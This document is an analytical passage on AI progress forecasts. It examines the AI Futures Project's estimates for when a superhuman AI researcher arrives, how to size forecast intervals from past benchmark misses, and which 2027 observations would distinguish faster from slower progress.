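The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's report. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. The prediction assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

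They reached these dates by extending several different trends:

| What the method extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's judgment in research, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's research tasks by level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up of research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The project's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

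The methods' dates agree to within about a year and a half, but several rely on Anthropic's data or METR's report about Anthropic, so an error there would move those dates together. The full model gives the earliest date because it also assumes that automated research will speed up progress further. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, its date moved later.

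The full model starts from a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, which is 80% of METR's doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). If Anthropic's true acceleration is 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives only 1.2. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected this year, so there would be much less reason to bring any date forward.

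The size of the revision is another reason for a wide interval. Less than three months earlier, the project's most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, then gave a 50% chance that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now the whole group expects it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues cite many sources of evidence for the change, but the biggest was METR's report about one company. Either the earlier forecasts were much too confident or the new ones rely too heavily on recent evidence.

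Others give similar dates for less demanding events. Todd, extending Anthropic's data, expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028, but such a system could advance research in some areas without replacing a whole research staff.

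The LEAP panel's benchmark forecasts are of little help in predicting progress to 2029, because AI has already reached the scores the experts forecast for 2030 on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd's 2030 forecast for FrontierMath, 97%, has not yet been reached, but the score is already 94%, which leaves almost no further progress to predict.

### How wide should an interval be?

Past misses are a better basis for a forecast interval than a feeling of confidence. On the four percentage-scored benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 missed by 0.55, 1.03, 0.57 and 0.03 on the logit scale, which gives a root mean square of 0.65. If misses follow a bell curve, 80% should be smaller than 1.28 × 0.65 = 0.83.

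This interval is for forecasts about one year ahead. At three years it should be wider, by an amount that depends on the cause of the errors. If they come from random jumps in both directions, they partly cancel out and the combined error grows with the square root of time, so the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide. If they come from a wrong slope, the error grows by the same amount every year, so the interval should be three times as wide.

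| Central forecast | 80% interval, one year | Three years, random jumps | Three years, wrong slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% to 70% | 19% to 81% | 8% to 92% |
| 80% | 64% to 90% | 49% to 94% | 25% to 98% |

Four misses from one survey in one year are very little data, and one good or bad generation of models affects all four. But the calculation gives a sensible minimum width for a forecast interval. When the slope is uncertain, an 80% interval for a single benchmark three years ahead can cover most of the scale. A forecaster who reports a much narrower interval should be able to explain why her slope is more reliable than the survey forecasters' was.

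The ECI has no ceiling, so a forecast of it can be more informative, but the forecast interval also has to allow for another change in slope. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the present slope is 13 to 18 points a year. A slope of 15 with a similar spread gives an 80% interval of about 206 to 218 for September 2029. This assumes that the slope stays constant for three years.

The data cover almost five years and contain one bend. If bends occur about once every five years, the chance of at least one in the next three is 1 - exp(-0.6) = 45%. The calculation below assumes that the next bend is as large as the last (a factor of 1.85), is equally likely to go up or down, and may come at any time in the three years.

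| Assumption | 80% interval for September 2029 |
|---|---|
| No bend | 206 to 218 |
| 45% chance of a bend, up or down | 200 to 233 |
| 45% chance of a bend, up twice as likely as down | 203 to 238 |

Allowing for a bend makes the interval almost three times as wide. It extends further upwards than downwards because multiplying a rate by 1.85 changes it more than dividing it by 1.85. The estimated frequency of bends is based on a single case and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A forecaster who accepts METR's account and believes the whole frontier has already begun to accelerate should also start from a higher rate, since a result of 257 is very unlikely even in the last row.

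A forecast of what AI systems will be able to do needs an even wider interval than a forecast of their benchmark scores, because it's also uncertain how well those scores reflect performance on real work. Forecasting the scores more accurately doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

### Which observations in 2027 would tell the scenarios apart?

By March 2027 the index would reach about 171 at the old rate, 175 at the present rate and 182 at twice the present rate. The 90% intervals for the leading models of late 2025 were about seven points wide, so a March reading could only roughly distinguish the present rate from a doubled one, and could hardly distinguish it from the old one. By September the three values would be 175, 182 and 197. A public model scoring 195 or more by then would be strong evidence of acceleration, especially if a second company came close, because one company's record could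 reflect a single unusually large training run.

A low reading would need more careful interpretation. If companies are holding back their best models, an index of 175 in September could mean delayed releases rather than slower progress. Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models with METR, and repeating that investigation, preferably at other companies too, would help distinguish between these explanations.

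Besides its staff interviews, METR (2026) published a survey in May that asked people how AI tools had changed the value of their work. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that their work was worth 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. They put the figure at 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If they report 4 or 5 times in March 2027, that would suggest an acceleration that users had not expected, though METR already doubts the size of the current estimates.

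OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks are a better check on real work. Between March and October 2026, the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 13% to 35%. If the log-odds of success keep rising at that rate, the share will be about 83% in October 2027, or about 62% at half the rate. If the ECI rises as fast as before but this share is only about 60% or lower by then, the gap between benchmarks and work is growing. The comparison is valid only if OpenAI keeps its method the same, and it has already changed it once.

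Todd suggests that people outside the AI companies watch revenue. The leading companies' revenue growth seemed to be accelerating in May, but this was due to Anthropic, whose growth may slow to the rate of the whole field now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Todd has also forecast that 12% of work tasks will be AI-assisted by 2027. The share was 5.7% at the end of 2025, when most of the LEAP panel had expected 4%.

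The superhuman researcher will be the hardest event to confirm. It is defined by a choice between a company's AI systems and its human staff, which no company is likely to face. The full model's date of February 2027 could therefore pass without it being clear whether the event had happened. If people still choose the research directions at the leading companies at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, most of the dates in the AI Futures Project's table will have been too early.
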